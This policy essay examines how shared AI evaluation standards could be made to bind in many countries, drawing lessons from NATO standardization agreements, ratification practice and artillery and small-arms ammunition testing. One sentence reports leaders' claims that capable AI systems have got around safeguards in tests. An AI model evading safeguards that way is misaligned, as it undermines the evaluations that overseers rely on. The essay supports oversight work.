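# Making shared AI safety standards bind in many countries: lessons from NATO standardization agreements

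## Shared AI testing standards and the countries that must carry them out

A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or methods for repeated use. Standards fix the distance between the rails of a railway track, the way a laboratory measures lead in drinking water, and the format banks use to send each other money. Governments are now working towards shared standards for AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Their main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A company trains such a model in one country, and people in many others can use it soon afterwards. A government that wants to know whether the model could break into a power company's computers therefore has good reason to want the same test as its neighbours, so that they can compare results.

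Countries in principle need to agree on a common test only once, but each must carry it out separately because no world regulator exists that could run it for all of them. Each national government, with its agencies and laboratories, needs the legal power to request access to a model, as well as money, computers, and some of the small number of people who know how to do the work. The job often falls to a national AI institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Many countries have no such body. Two governments can therefore sign the same standard and still have no testing practices in common three years later.

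### From signature to effect

Saying that a country "has adopted" a standard can mean any of five things. Suppose a standard requires only that a government laboratory spend two weeks trying to get past a frontier model's safeguards with prompts, and report what it found, before the developer releases the model.

1. **Signing.** A minister puts the country's name to the standard.
2. **Adopting a rule.** Parliament or a ministry orders developers to hand over each model before release.
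3. **Installing the means.** The laboratory hires people who can attack a model, buys computing time, and settles with the developers how it will get access.
4. **Applying the rule.** The laboratory tests the next model, and the one after that, for the full two weeks each time.
5. **Achieving the purpose.** Developers repair what the laboratory finds, or hold the model back, and the models that reach the public are harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been.

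A country implements a shared AI testing standard by issuing the rule, setting up a laboratory and running the tests. The standard is effective if this makes AI systems safer. Paper adoption means a country formally accepts the standard without doing what it requires.

A country can stop at any stage of carrying out a standard, and some failures are easier to detect than others. If it signs but passes no rule, anyone who can read its law gazette will notice. If it passes a rule but has no laboratory, the failure is harder to detect because the government can truthfully say that the standard is national law. The failure is even harder to detect if the laboratory has a director and a website but tests only two models in a year when developers release nine. Even if every country does everything the standard requires, safety may not improve, because developers ignore the reports or the test is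 bad. Pressuring governments won't fix a bad test, which needs a better standard, and this is the practical reason for distinguishing implementation from effectiveness.

NATO has had this problem for decades. Its members write standards so that one ally's ammunition fits another's rifles and one ally's tanker can refuel another's aircraft. They agree to implement a standard, in whole or in part, through standardization agreements (STANAGs). NATO calls each member's formal response ratification, although it has nothing to do with a parliament ratifying a treaty. Each member is then responsible for implementing the standard at home. A member may ratify with reservations, which formally state the parts it will not implement fully or at all. It may also ratify without giving an implementation date, or ratify and never implement. NATO cannot implement the standards for its members because, according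 to its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), the allies develop their military capabilities almost entirely at the national level. Failure to implement a standard can be harder to notice with AI, since a country that never runs an AI test may notice nothing for years, while an ally that ignores a refuelling standard finds out when the hose does not fit, probably during an exercise with other allies.

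### What governments have agreed on AI

As of December 2026 the main shared arrangements are a network of testing bodies and two political declarations.

Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and other governments set up their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government announced an agreement to link the institutes in a network, and they met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to begin work. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are still the members, and China has never been one.

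By February 2026 the group had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK institute, AISI, coordinates the Network in 2026, and its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science underlying evaluation. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Secretary of Commerce has told the Center to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), however, says that the Center takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. Most delegations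 to most standards bodies promote national interests, but the statement suggests that the US would probably oppose a proposal to let the Network impose requirements on its members.

The international network of AI safety institutes does not currently bind its members to shared testing standards. Its founders described it as a forum, and their mission statement qualifies each of its four plans, for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may run joint tests and share the results of their domestic tests. In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed a first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document consists of recommendations for third-party evaluators. Members don't have to follow it or tell each other whether they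 do.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members left open what information evaluators should share, and participants could not agree how flexible a template for test reports should be. These questions are more than clerical, because they largely determine whether an official in Ottawa can compare a result from Seoul with one from London. A voluntary group of technical specialists is probably the right place to work out the answers, but it is poorly suited to making anyone use them.

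The first of the two declarations, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, came out on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. The launch-day copy, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, with Norway and Finland first, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The list extends well beyond the countries with AI institutes and includes Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. When the Dutch government published the text the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. American and Chinese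 companies build the strongest models, so the two governments with the most power over those companies were not among the signatories.

The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in all regions can get trusted evaluation. They also say UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

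The leaders' call asks for mandatory testing, and they addressed part of it to themselves. A company can promise to test its own models but cannot require its competitors to test theirs. Governments can require it, but no signatory commits in the text to doing so. The leaders also argue that action is needed because capable AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests. If that is right, a country could run an agreed test faithfully and still learn less from it than it thought.

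France's absence in September made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own meeting at the Élysée Palace. Around 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, which the French call the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of the governments had been on the September list from its first day. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary,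 Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Even the official copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Timing may explain most of that, since the Canadian page describes the list as open and still changing. It less obviously explains a difference in wording. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits "verification". This is a one-word difference in a preamble and may just be left over from an earlier draft, but it is not an encouraging start for anyone hoping that the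 same standard will mean the same thing in nine capitals.

The Paris signatories' promises vary in strength, as their verbs show. They *commit* to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They *agree* to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold test protocols and results, for example. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories *recognize the value* of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

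The most important clause for a shared standard commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under the oversight of those same authorities. Each country may therefore decide for itself which standards count, so nine governments could fully comply while using nine different tests.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, since the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, but CeSIA somewhat underrates the promise to publish. If governments agree on a format, outsiders will be able to check which of them have published in it, and most diplomatic texts don't allow that kind of check. The promise still needs a deadline, because without one no government can be late in publishing.

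On the points that bear most directly on implementation, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Deadline | Reporting | Check on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | None | No duty; members share results "as appropriate" | None |
| September call | None | No duty; signatories ask for shared reporting of serious incidents | None yet; UN members should explore an institution that could enable verification |
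| Paris Declaration | None | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings, with no start date | None; national authorities and third-party evaluators check developers |

Under the Paris text, governments check companies. None of the three texts has governments check one another, which is where a shared standard carried out by many countries is weakest.

Some countries are already past the signing stage. The European Union has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models in its AI Act. The United States signed neither declaration but has a government body working on evaluation, which gives it a good part of the means to carry out testing standards. Whether a country has signed therefore doesn't show whether it has those means. Smaller groups of countries are also acting. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada announced that they would work on interoperable security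 standards for AI and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

### NATO's own work on testing AI

NATO is trying to give its members common ways of judging AI. In February 2023 it announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board would write a certification standard for responsible AI, to help companies and institutions show that new systems fit the Principles of Responsible Use that the allies had adopted in 2021. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allied leaders endorsed in June 2025, refers to these principles but not to the certification standard. The plan emphasizes speed. Allies should generally bring a new technology into service within 24 months, and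 finish testing and integrating it within 12 months of finding a candidate. NATO is to award "Innovation Badges" to products that have come through trials, for instance at the test centres of its start-up accelerator, DIANA, and interested allies will pilot standing test ranges. A badge is evidence that a product is mature and has passed security vetting, not that an AI system behaves responsibly. The plan also aims to accelerate allies' acceptance of each other's certificates "on a voluntary basis", and allies remain responsible for carrying out the whole plan.

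Shared testing is partly in pilots, and recognition of certificates is optional. *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, a NATO Association of Canada commentary on NATO's 2025 science and technology report, describes the common testing frameworks that autonomous systems need as still a patchwork. It adds that differing security classifications and commercial secrecy keep allies from pooling data or auditing systems together. This is one junior researcher's reading from outside NATO, not the result of an inspection, but the obstacle is plausible, and civilian testers face it too. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible but would have evaluators withhold sensitive cyber datasets, because a good test of whether a model can attack computers is also somewhat useful to an attacker.

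### Twelve invented countries

In an invented example, twelve countries adopt a common test of how far a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks by itself. Under the standard, a laboratory builds a closed network of computers and gives the model a goal, a fixed set of tools, a fixed amount of computing time and no human help. The score is the number of steps the model completes between the first break-in and full control of the network. Each country promises to run the test on every frontier model before its release there, and to send the score to the other eleven. They give themselves two years to prepare.

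Two of the twelve countries are home to companies that build frontier models. Three have no laboratory, do not intend to build one, and would much rather rely on a neighbour's results. The others have some expertise, in some cases a whole institute and in others four people in a ministry.

In this invented case, all twelve governments report after two years that they have adopted the standard. Ten have issued a rule. Seven have a laboratory that could run the test, and four of those run it on every model the rule covers. In one country, a developer has delayed a release because of a test score. That country's minister wants to know which other governments are running the test, but can't find out by asking them because all eleven have already reported that they adopted the standard.

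## How a NATO standard passes from agreement to national use

A NATO standard normally comes as two documents. The first contains the technical content, such as the dimensions of a fuel coupling or the steps for refuelling an aircraft in flight. The second is the STANAG, a covering document of a few pages in which the participating countries agree to implement the first. In May 2018 NATO had 1,203 promulgated (formally issued) standards, according to *NATO Standardization Documents Development Process*, a briefing from the NATO Standardization Office (Cristofari and Schmaglowski, 2018). About half concerned equipment, and nearly all the rest concerned operations, including doctrine, procedures and training.

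The *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents*, known as AAP-03, sets out the procedure (NATO, 2022). The current text appears to be Edition K, Version 2, of October 2022, since the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine still listed it, with no successor, in its August 2026 catalogue of NATO standards in force. Version 2 mainly updated the intellectual property rules, so the procedure itself dates from 2018.

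### The seven phases

1. Someone identifies a need. NATO's leaders can order a standard from above, or any interested party can propose one.
2. The allies confirm that they need the proposed standard and have the people to work on it. (They can't reject an order from above, because their leaders have already agreed to it.) A senior committee, called the tasking authority, then defines the work.
3. A working group of experts looks for a civilian standard that would do the job, and writes a new one only if it finds nothing to adopt, adapt or develop jointly with a civilian body. It also drafts the STANAG.
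4. Each ally decides whether and how it will implement the standard, and sends NATO its answer. This is ratification.
5. The NATO Standardization Office promulgates the standard and distributes it.
6. Each ally implements it.
7. The working group reviews the standard at least every five years and recommends keeping, changing or cancelling it.

The allies work together in most of these phases, but each acts separately in the fourth and sixth. If a review in the seventh phase leads to a major change, NATO issues a new edition and the allies return to the fourth phase, where each must ratify again. The tasking authority can approve a minor amendment by itself. A country therefore commits itself to a particular edition, not to later ones.

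### A commitment without a treaty

According to an older law article, *The Common Application of the Laws of War Within the NATO-Forces*, STANAGs are "merely administrative agreements", which defence ministries can conclude without going to the legislature. *International Agreements* (1987), a US Department of Defense directive on negotiating and recording such agreements, excluded standardization agreements. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the system as "basically voluntary", although states can in some cases agree to make a particular standard mandatory.

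Ratification is voluntary in the sense that each country chooses its own response to a standard. It is then supposed to keep to that response, because AAP-03 says allies "shall" implement standards in accordance with their ratification responses. Obligations therefore differ between countries, and each country writes its own. AAP-03 contains no penalty for an ally that falls short. A tasking authority must monitor the information that allies send in and, if necessary, "take actions to encourage" them to implement the standards that matter most to NATO's defence plans.

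NATO also issues non-binding standardization recommendations (STANRECs). It uses them only for equipment, and only for useful practices that allied forces don't need in order to work together. Allies approve a STANREC without committing to use the standards it covers, and NATO only asks for feedback on whether they use them. The guidance for evaluators that the network of AI institutes completed in 2026 is much closer to a STANREC than to a STANAG. Neither kind of document has much enforcement behind it, so the practical advantage of a STANAG is that every government must state its position.

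Even after a country gives NATO a firm answer, a national authority has to tell mechanics and pilots what to do differently, usually through its own rules. The US Department of the Air Force, for example, has an instruction on developing, ratifying and implementing standardization agreements. It applies to civilian employees, reservists and the Space Force as well as the regular Air Force.

### The six answers

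An ally can answer a ratification request in six ways. NATO counts four of them towards promulgation.

| Answer | What the country undertakes | Counts towards promulgation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | To implement the whole standard on a stated timescale | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | To implement the standard on a stated timescale, except for the parts it names | Yes |
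| Ratifying, future implementation | To implement the whole standard, at no stated time | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | To implement the standard at no stated time, except for the parts it names | Yes |
| Not ratifying | Nothing; the country must say whether it objects to promulgation or merely cannot implement the standard | No, and an objection stops the process |
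| Not participating | Nothing; the country lacks the relevant capability, cannot study the document or does not wish to take part | No |

A country can attach comments as well as reservations, but a comment must not limit what the country will do. This rule helps anyone reading the answers later tell real exceptions from general remarks. Countries must state their reservations and should review them periodically to see whether they still need them.

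AAP-03 sets no limit on how much of a standard a country may exclude, whereas treaty law rules out reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose. Suppose a refuelling standard covers the hose coupling and the radio procedure. One country excludes the coupling by reservation, and another excludes the radio procedure. NATO would count both answers as positive, although the first country's aircraft may be unable to connect to an ally's tanker and the second country's pilots may not know what to say to its crew.

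A country that ratifies without an implementation date should give one as soon as it has a schedule, but AAP-03 does not say how long it may go without one. A navy that will replace its radios when it next replaces its ships may honestly not know when that will be, and an invented date would be worse than none. But a government with no plan can give the same answer, and other allies can't tell the two cases apart from the form.

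### How Greece chooses its answer

AAP-03 lists what countries should consider before they answer, including their procurement plans, the services affected, the money available and any national limits on what they can do. Each country decides how to organize this work. Myriounis (2018), writing as the NATO standardization manager at the Hellenic National Defence General Staff, described Greece's process in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*.

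When a request arrives, Greece's national representative brings together experts, who set up a project team if necessary. They first establish whether the standard relates to a capability that Greece has, and then whether there is a validated need to work with allies in that area. Next, they assess what Greece would have to change in its command structure, doctrine, training, technical systems, budget and laws, and whether the change would be worth the cost. Finally, they forecast when Greece could implement the standard. The team recommends an answer, the director of defence planning decides on it and on the forecast, and the representative checks the decision against AAP-03 and signs.

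The sequence connects the answer with the budget, where many promises of this kind probably fail. Myriounis put the cost of interoperability at up to 40% of the budget for acquiring and maintaining military systems, without giving a source. Even half that share would explain why a planning director makes the final decision rather than a technical expert. Myriounis also recommended making standards part of defence planning from the start, so that forces acquire equipment that already works with their allies', and gave the example of a system that aircraft and ships use to identify each other as friendly. Adding such a system later generally means paying for the work twice.

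This official's account describes how the procedure should work and what Greece considers. It does not cover how often Greece gives a date or keeps to it.

### From answers to promulgation

The number of positive answers needed varies by standard. The responsible tasking authority sets the threshold, which NATO calls the promulgation criteria, and confirms or refines it before the request goes out. It considers how urgently the allies need the standard, how much the standard affects their ability to work together, and which countries contribute most to the capability. Cristofari and Schmaglowski warned that a majority is probably the wrong default for most standards. A standard for aerial tankers would be nearly useless if the countries that own the tankers did not support it, even if a large majority of allies did.

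The tasking authority also decides how long countries have to answer. Edition K removed the fixed timelines of the previous edition. If the answers don't meet the criteria by the deadline, the authority can extend it, send the draft back to the working group or abandon the work. NATO recommends an extension particularly when the criteria have almost been met. If the authority does nothing for six months, the Standardization Office warns the authority's staff, and after another six months of inaction the Office withdraws the draft.

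Any ally can stop the process by objecting within the time allowed, however many others have answered positively. Declining to ratify or staying out does not stop it. This veto helps explain why the other answers are lenient. A government with doubts about one chapter can record a reservation, and a government with no money can leave out the date, so neither has to block a standard that its allies want. As a result, the number of positive answers is a rather poor guide to how many countries will use the standard.

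Once the answers meet the criteria and nobody has objected, the Standardization Office asks the allies for permission to promulgate the standard. They have ten working days to object under a silence procedure. Kaitsevägi's *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026), the Estonian Defence Forces' guide to handling NATO standards, defines this as a procedure with a deadline in which silence means consent. If nobody objects, the office promulgates the standard; otherwise, the matter goes back to the tasking authority.

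Treating silence as consent is reasonable once countries have had a chance to answer, but it is a poor measure of commitment, because a ministry that has studied the document and one that has not read it can both stay silent. NATO relies on silence much more heavily in its fast-track procedure, reserved for urgent and exceptional cases, where the only condition for promulgation is that no ally objects by the deadline. In principle, NATO could promulgate a standard this way before any country had promised to implement it. The working group must then review the standard within two years, and the tasking authority may cancel it if it has not met a second set of criteria, similar to the ordinary ones. Governments worried about the next generation of AI models might well want a procedure like this, because it would give them a common text sooner, but they would still have to obtain commitments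 to implement it afterwards.

A standard normally comes into force on the day of promulgation, whether or not a given country is ready. If all participants need to change over at the same time, NATO can set a common date, called the NATO Effective Date. This would suit a new signalling code, which could cause serious problems if ships in the same fleet adopted it at different times. The tasking authority works out the date from the implementation dates that countries give in their answers, and should confirm it one month beforehand. It cannot use undated answers to work out the date, although they still count as positive.

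### An invented count

Suppose that NATO's 32 members answer a request to ratify a new standard. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Members |
|---|---:|
| Ratifying and implementing, with a date | 6 |
| Ratifying and implementing, with a date and reservations | 8 |
| Ratifying, with no date | 12 |
| Not ratifying, without objecting | 2 |
| Not participating | 4 |

The first three rows add up to 26 positive answers, or about four members in five. Only 14 of the 26 include a date, and eight of those 14 exclude part of the standard, which leaves six full, dated commitments. None of the 32 answers is evidence that anyone uses the standard, because that evidence has to come from what the countries do later. NATO's actual implementation figures are separate from these counts.

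Whether NATO promulgates this standard depends on the threshold set by the tasking authority. If the authority had required 20 positive answers, the standard would pass, even if none of the 26 positive answers included a date. If it had required positive answers from all five members that own the relevant aircraft, the standard would be held up if any of those five were among the two members that declined or the four that stayed out. In either case, a NATO official could truthfully announce that 26 allies have ratified.

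In the fictional example of twelve countries with a common cyberattack test, each government reported only that it had adopted the standard. If the governments had used NATO's six answers, the minister who wanted to know about the other countries could have seen which had given a date, which had made exceptions, and which had promised nothing definite. The minister would still have needed another way to find out whether those countries' laboratories were running the test.

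### After promulgation

Countries that miss the ratification deadline must still answer, but they face no further deadline. Under AAP-03 they "shall respond at any time after promulgation". Allies may also change their answers at any time, and a country that finds it can't implement a standard as promised must do so. Such an update may make the record more accurate by weakening the country's commitment.

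For example, NATO promulgated a standard on environmental documentation for training on 30 September 2024. An official at Estonia's defence ministry approved it on 25 June 2025, nearly nine months later. The ministry's implementing order, *NATO standardimisdokumentide rakendamine* (Kaitseministeerium, 2025), followed on 11 September 2025 and set the implementation date at 1 September, ten days earlier. The work may already have been complete and only the paperwork late, but the dates don't show whether it was. The delay was probably harmless for environmental documents. With a similar delay in adopting an AI test, the model it was meant for could easily no longer be new by the time the test was adopted.

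NATO defines implementation as performing an obligation laid down in a STANAG, and an ally has done this when it has met the requirements in the STANAG's section on implementation. A vague section would make implementation easy to claim, but NATO requires drafters to list specific actions. For an operational standard, these may include changing national doctrine and training courses and using the standard in exercises. For an equipment standard, they may include changing technical specifications and procurement programmes or taking part in trials. In 2020 NATO also issued separate advice on writing this section, which suggests that drafters needed help with it.

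Each ally reports its own progress through an electronic tool. The ally enters the national document that puts the standard into effect, any reservations and comments, and the intended and actual implementation dates. It gives separate dates for its army, navy and air force, so it can report accurately when one service is ready and another is not. The entries listed in AAP-03 do not include test results.

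Testing appears in the questions that NATO suggests countries consider when they assess themselves. One is whether implementation has been "tested/checked". For equipment, another is whether specific tests have certified that it conforms to the standard. For operational standards, a third is whether forces follow the standard only in multinational operations and exercises. This last question is useful because a force can follow a standard in front of its allies and do something else at home. But allies "may" consider these questions and don't have to, and AAP-03 does not require anyone outside the country to check the answers.

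Individual countries can set stricter requirements for themselves. The Estonian Defence Forces separate the decision to approve a standard from the order to implement it, and the order names the unit responsible and a deadline. At the deadline, that unit must report who did what, and when. The Defence Forces also provide for spot checks, but these test whether Estonian military documents cite NATO standards correctly, and the units still report on their own implementation.

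NATO carries out some checks of its own outside this procedure. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) describes an evaluation programme, under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, that assesses whether military units can carry out their assigned missions. NATO standards are essential to the programme, so a unit that has ignored an important one may well do badly. But the programme does not check whether each country has implemented each standard it ratified, so a country can pass with the units it sends and leave the rest of its forces unchanged.

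## What NATO's record shows about ratified standards

NATO asks every ally to report when it has put a standard into effect, but for some standards, most allies still had not reported years after NATO issued them. A NATO briefing for a US defence standardization conference in 2020 gave the number of implementation reports for eleven publications, most of them doctrine for joint operations by armies, navies and air forces.

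| Publication | Subject | Issued | Implementation reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AJP-3.13 | Deploying and redeploying forces | 2008 | 14 |
| AJP-2.3 | Intelligence from human sources | 2013 | 11 |
| AJP-3.14 | Protecting forces | 2015 | 13 |
| AJP-2 | Intelligence, counter-intelligence and security | 2016 | 12 |
| AJP-2.7 | Joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 2016 | 12 |
| AJP-3.17 | Geospatial support | 2016 | 9 |
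| AJP-3.11 | Weather and ocean support | 2016 | 8 |
| ATP-32 | Oceanography and rapid environmental assessment | 2016 | 5 |
| AJEPP-3 | Environmental management | 2017 | 6 |
| AJP-3.8 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence | 2018 | 8 |
| AJP-2.6 | Imagery intelligence | 2018 | 7 |

NATO had 29 members from June 2017 until March 2020. If all 29 had reported on all eleven publications, NATO would have received 319 reports. It received 105, about a third, and each publication had reports from fewer than half the members.

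Delay probably explains some of the shortfall. The three oldest publications had 11 to 14 reports each, and the three newest had 6 to 8. But the oldest had been out for about a decade, and even 14 reports is not many for that long. Part of the gap may not be a shortfall, because a country that declined to ratify or stayed out does not have to report. Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Slovakia have no coast, which may help explain why only five countries reported on oceanography. A fair implementation rate would divide the number of reports by the number of countries that had promised to implement the publication by then, but NATO's list does not include that second number.

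A country may have implemented a standard even if it has not filed a report. Its army may teach the doctrine in every staff course even though nobody has updated the database since the responsible officer changed jobs. A country can also file a truthful report when its units have never read the manual, because the report only has to name a national document and a date.

For other standards, NATO's staff charted how allies had answered ratification requests. They put promises to implement at no stated date in the same category as no response, although such promises count towards promulgation. The staff evidently gave them much less weight as a sign of who would use a standard.

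In 2018, between 4 and 11 allies also missed more than half the meetings of each of NATO's standardization boards, which covered air, land, maritime, joint, logistics and medical matters. A small defence ministry can't send an expert to every meeting, and a country can follow a standard it did not help to write. Still, the staff asked allies to send more experts, review how far their own forces used NATO standards, and make using them an objective of exercises. They also wanted NATO's readiness reports to cover the use of standards. Unlike a count of completed forms, exercises and readiness reports could provide some evidence that forces use the standards.

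These counts are several years old, and NATO now has 32 members. According to *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025), NATO's military headquarters in Europe writes an annual report on standardization that identifies shortfalls but does not prescribe remedies.

### Artillery shells

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine received American, British, French and German howitzers that all fire 155 mm ammunition. The main components of a 155 mm round are a projectile, a fuze, a propellant charge and a primer. Countries donated different components, and Ukraine's supply system mixed them. Osman Tasman, a former land armaments adviser at NATO, recalled in European Security & Defence in January 2026 that gunners began sending headquarters photographs of the parts, asking which they could safely fire together and from which gun. Experts could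 answer only if some country had tested that combination and reported it, or if they knew enough to make an estimate.

NATO did have a standard for this ammunition. But in October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, told Reuters that 14 of NATO's 31 members had reserved the right to deviate from it.

Bauer gave a commercial explanation, comparing arms makers to printer companies that make their money on ink. If a gun takes only its maker's shells, the customer has to keep buying them. He said defence budgets had shrunk after the Cold War, and with fewer buyers and less money, everybody was protecting their own industry. NATO's lenient rules on reservations make such protection easy.

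Bauer overstated the case in two places. He suggested that 14 reservations meant 14 types of shell, but two countries can reserve the right to deviate and then buy the same one. And the shells generally do fit. Reuters reported in July 2024, according to the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi, that all the howitzers could fire the various 155 mm shells, but that a crew without the right data for a shell might miss by tens of metres. Officials said that companies sometimes failed to supply all the data. Tasman adds that warranty and maintenance contracts often allow only certain brands of ammunition. Bauer's argument about printers and ink therefore largely holds, because a manufacturer can tie customers to its shells without changing their shape.

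Commerce explains only part of this, because there are also too many combinations of gun and ammunition to test. A NATO staff study of five major producing countries found more than 60,000 theoretical combinations. It doesn't take many products to reach that number. For example, 5 guns, 20 projectiles, 15 fuzes, 10 charges and 4 primers (invented figures) give 5 × 20 × 15 × 10 × 4 = 60,000 combinations. Many are plainly useless or unsafe, but nobody can afford to test all the others, and each country tests only what it buys. Countries report their results to NATO, which compiles them without certifying anything. When Tasman wrote, the compilation had no data on systems that entered service after the mid-1990s, although NATO's experts were preparing a new digital edition. Each country decides for itself whether to trust another's result, and many repeat the test.

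Before NATO's Washington summit in July 2024, an unnamed NATO official admitted that standardization had been "good on paper but not so good in the field", according to a report in Business Recorder. At the summit, NATO leaders pledged to implement standards faster, and told defence ministers to review progress regularly and agree on any measures needed. The same pledge requires each ally to write a national plan for arms production and report every year against measurable outcomes, but has no such requirement for standards.

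In February 2025 defence ministers endorsed an updated production plan. NATO (2025) says allies "have been invited" to share data on which munitions are interchangeable, enforce NATO munitions standards in their contracts with industry, and endorse an Ammunition Recognition Programme. The programme aims to reduce repeat testing by having countries rely on each other's certificates. An invitation is weak, but a standard enforced by contract binds the manufacturer, which can't enter a reservation after signing.

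In the most ambitious step, nine allies agreed in July 2026 to develop a prototype of a generic 155 mm round that every ally could use. They were Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Türkiye (NATO, 2026). The group does not include the United States, Britain, France or Germany, whose guns Ukraine was trying to supply with shells. Neither the 2025 plan nor the 2026 announcement mentions any country giving up its reservation.

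### Rifle and machine-gun ammunition

NATO has long had a much stricter system for small-arms ammunition. The allies ratified a standard for a 7.62 mm cartridge in 1957, and a Canadian design became the first to qualify under it in 1959. The fullest account of the procedure is *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (Geddes, 2007). Geddes was the US delegate to the NATO group that runs the system and was presenting its achievements, but the rules are specific enough to judge on their own.

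The STANAG for each calibre sets the cartridge's outer dimensions and the performance it must reach. A separate manual specifies the test methods and equipment, how many rounds to fire, and what counts as a failure. An ally may submit a design once its own forces have declared it safe and bought or produced it. Manufacturers can't submit designs by themselves.

NATO has two regional test centres for this work, at Pendine in Wales and Independence, Missouri. In 2007 it also had 12 certified national centres, which staff from the regional centres inspected. In one of the most important tests, staff fire the new ammunition through weapons from several countries at about −54, 22 and 52 °C. The group had approved 22 weapons from eight countries for this test, and it surveyed the allies to check that the selection still resembled what soldiers carried.

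If the design passes, the country may print the NATO symbol of interchangeability on the packaging. Ammunition can also carry a design mark, which means only that the manufacturer built it to a design that satisfies the STANAG. A soldier checking whether cartridges will work in an ally's rifle should look for the symbol.

To keep the symbol, the country must submit a sample from each manufacturer every year. Otherwise it cannot put the symbol on current or future production. If a sample fails, the country loses the symbol until a new sample passes. It must also remove the symbol from the affected ammunition or keep that ammunition away from multinational forces, and the group decides what to do with rounds made earlier. Testers check stored ammunition again after intervals such as 10, 15 and 20 years.

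By 2007, 95 designs from 12 of NATO's 26 members had qualified. Only 28 of them were still in production, so the yearly test covered far fewer than 95. But the testing was probably more than a formality, because it found faults, including some in the weapons. Problems with ejecting cartridges from Britain's L85A1 rifle led to an improvement programme, and Italy's Beretta redesigned a magazine. NATO dropped a French machine gun and a Spanish rifle from its set of test weapons because of defects.

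Qualification also has commercial value, because NATO's procurement agency buys only qualified designs of standard small-arms ammunition through its ammunition partnership. Countries can still opt out for training rounds or purely national use. Tasman attributes the remaining problems to occasional non-compliance by countries rather than a gap in the system.

### Why the two systems differ

Countries may be more likely to follow a standard when somebody checks. A shared laboratory test-fires rifle ammunition, and a country whose ammunition fails does not get a mark it wants. For artillery, each country judges its own tests, and NATO files the results. Both standards are voluntary and NATO runs both, so the difference in checking could explain why countries follow one more closely than the other.

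Small-arms and artillery ammunition differ in other ways too. A rifle cartridge is a single sealed item, whereas gunners assemble an artillery round from parts that may come from four companies. Artillery tests cost far more, results in the open air are hard to reproduce, and experts struggle to choose a reference gun. The small-arms system also began when the allies remembered fighting the Second World War with incompatible ammunition and expected a Warsaw Pact invasion. It was three decades old when the market shrank in the way Bauer described. Causation may also run partly in the other direction, with countries accepting joint tests because they had already agreed on the cartridge.

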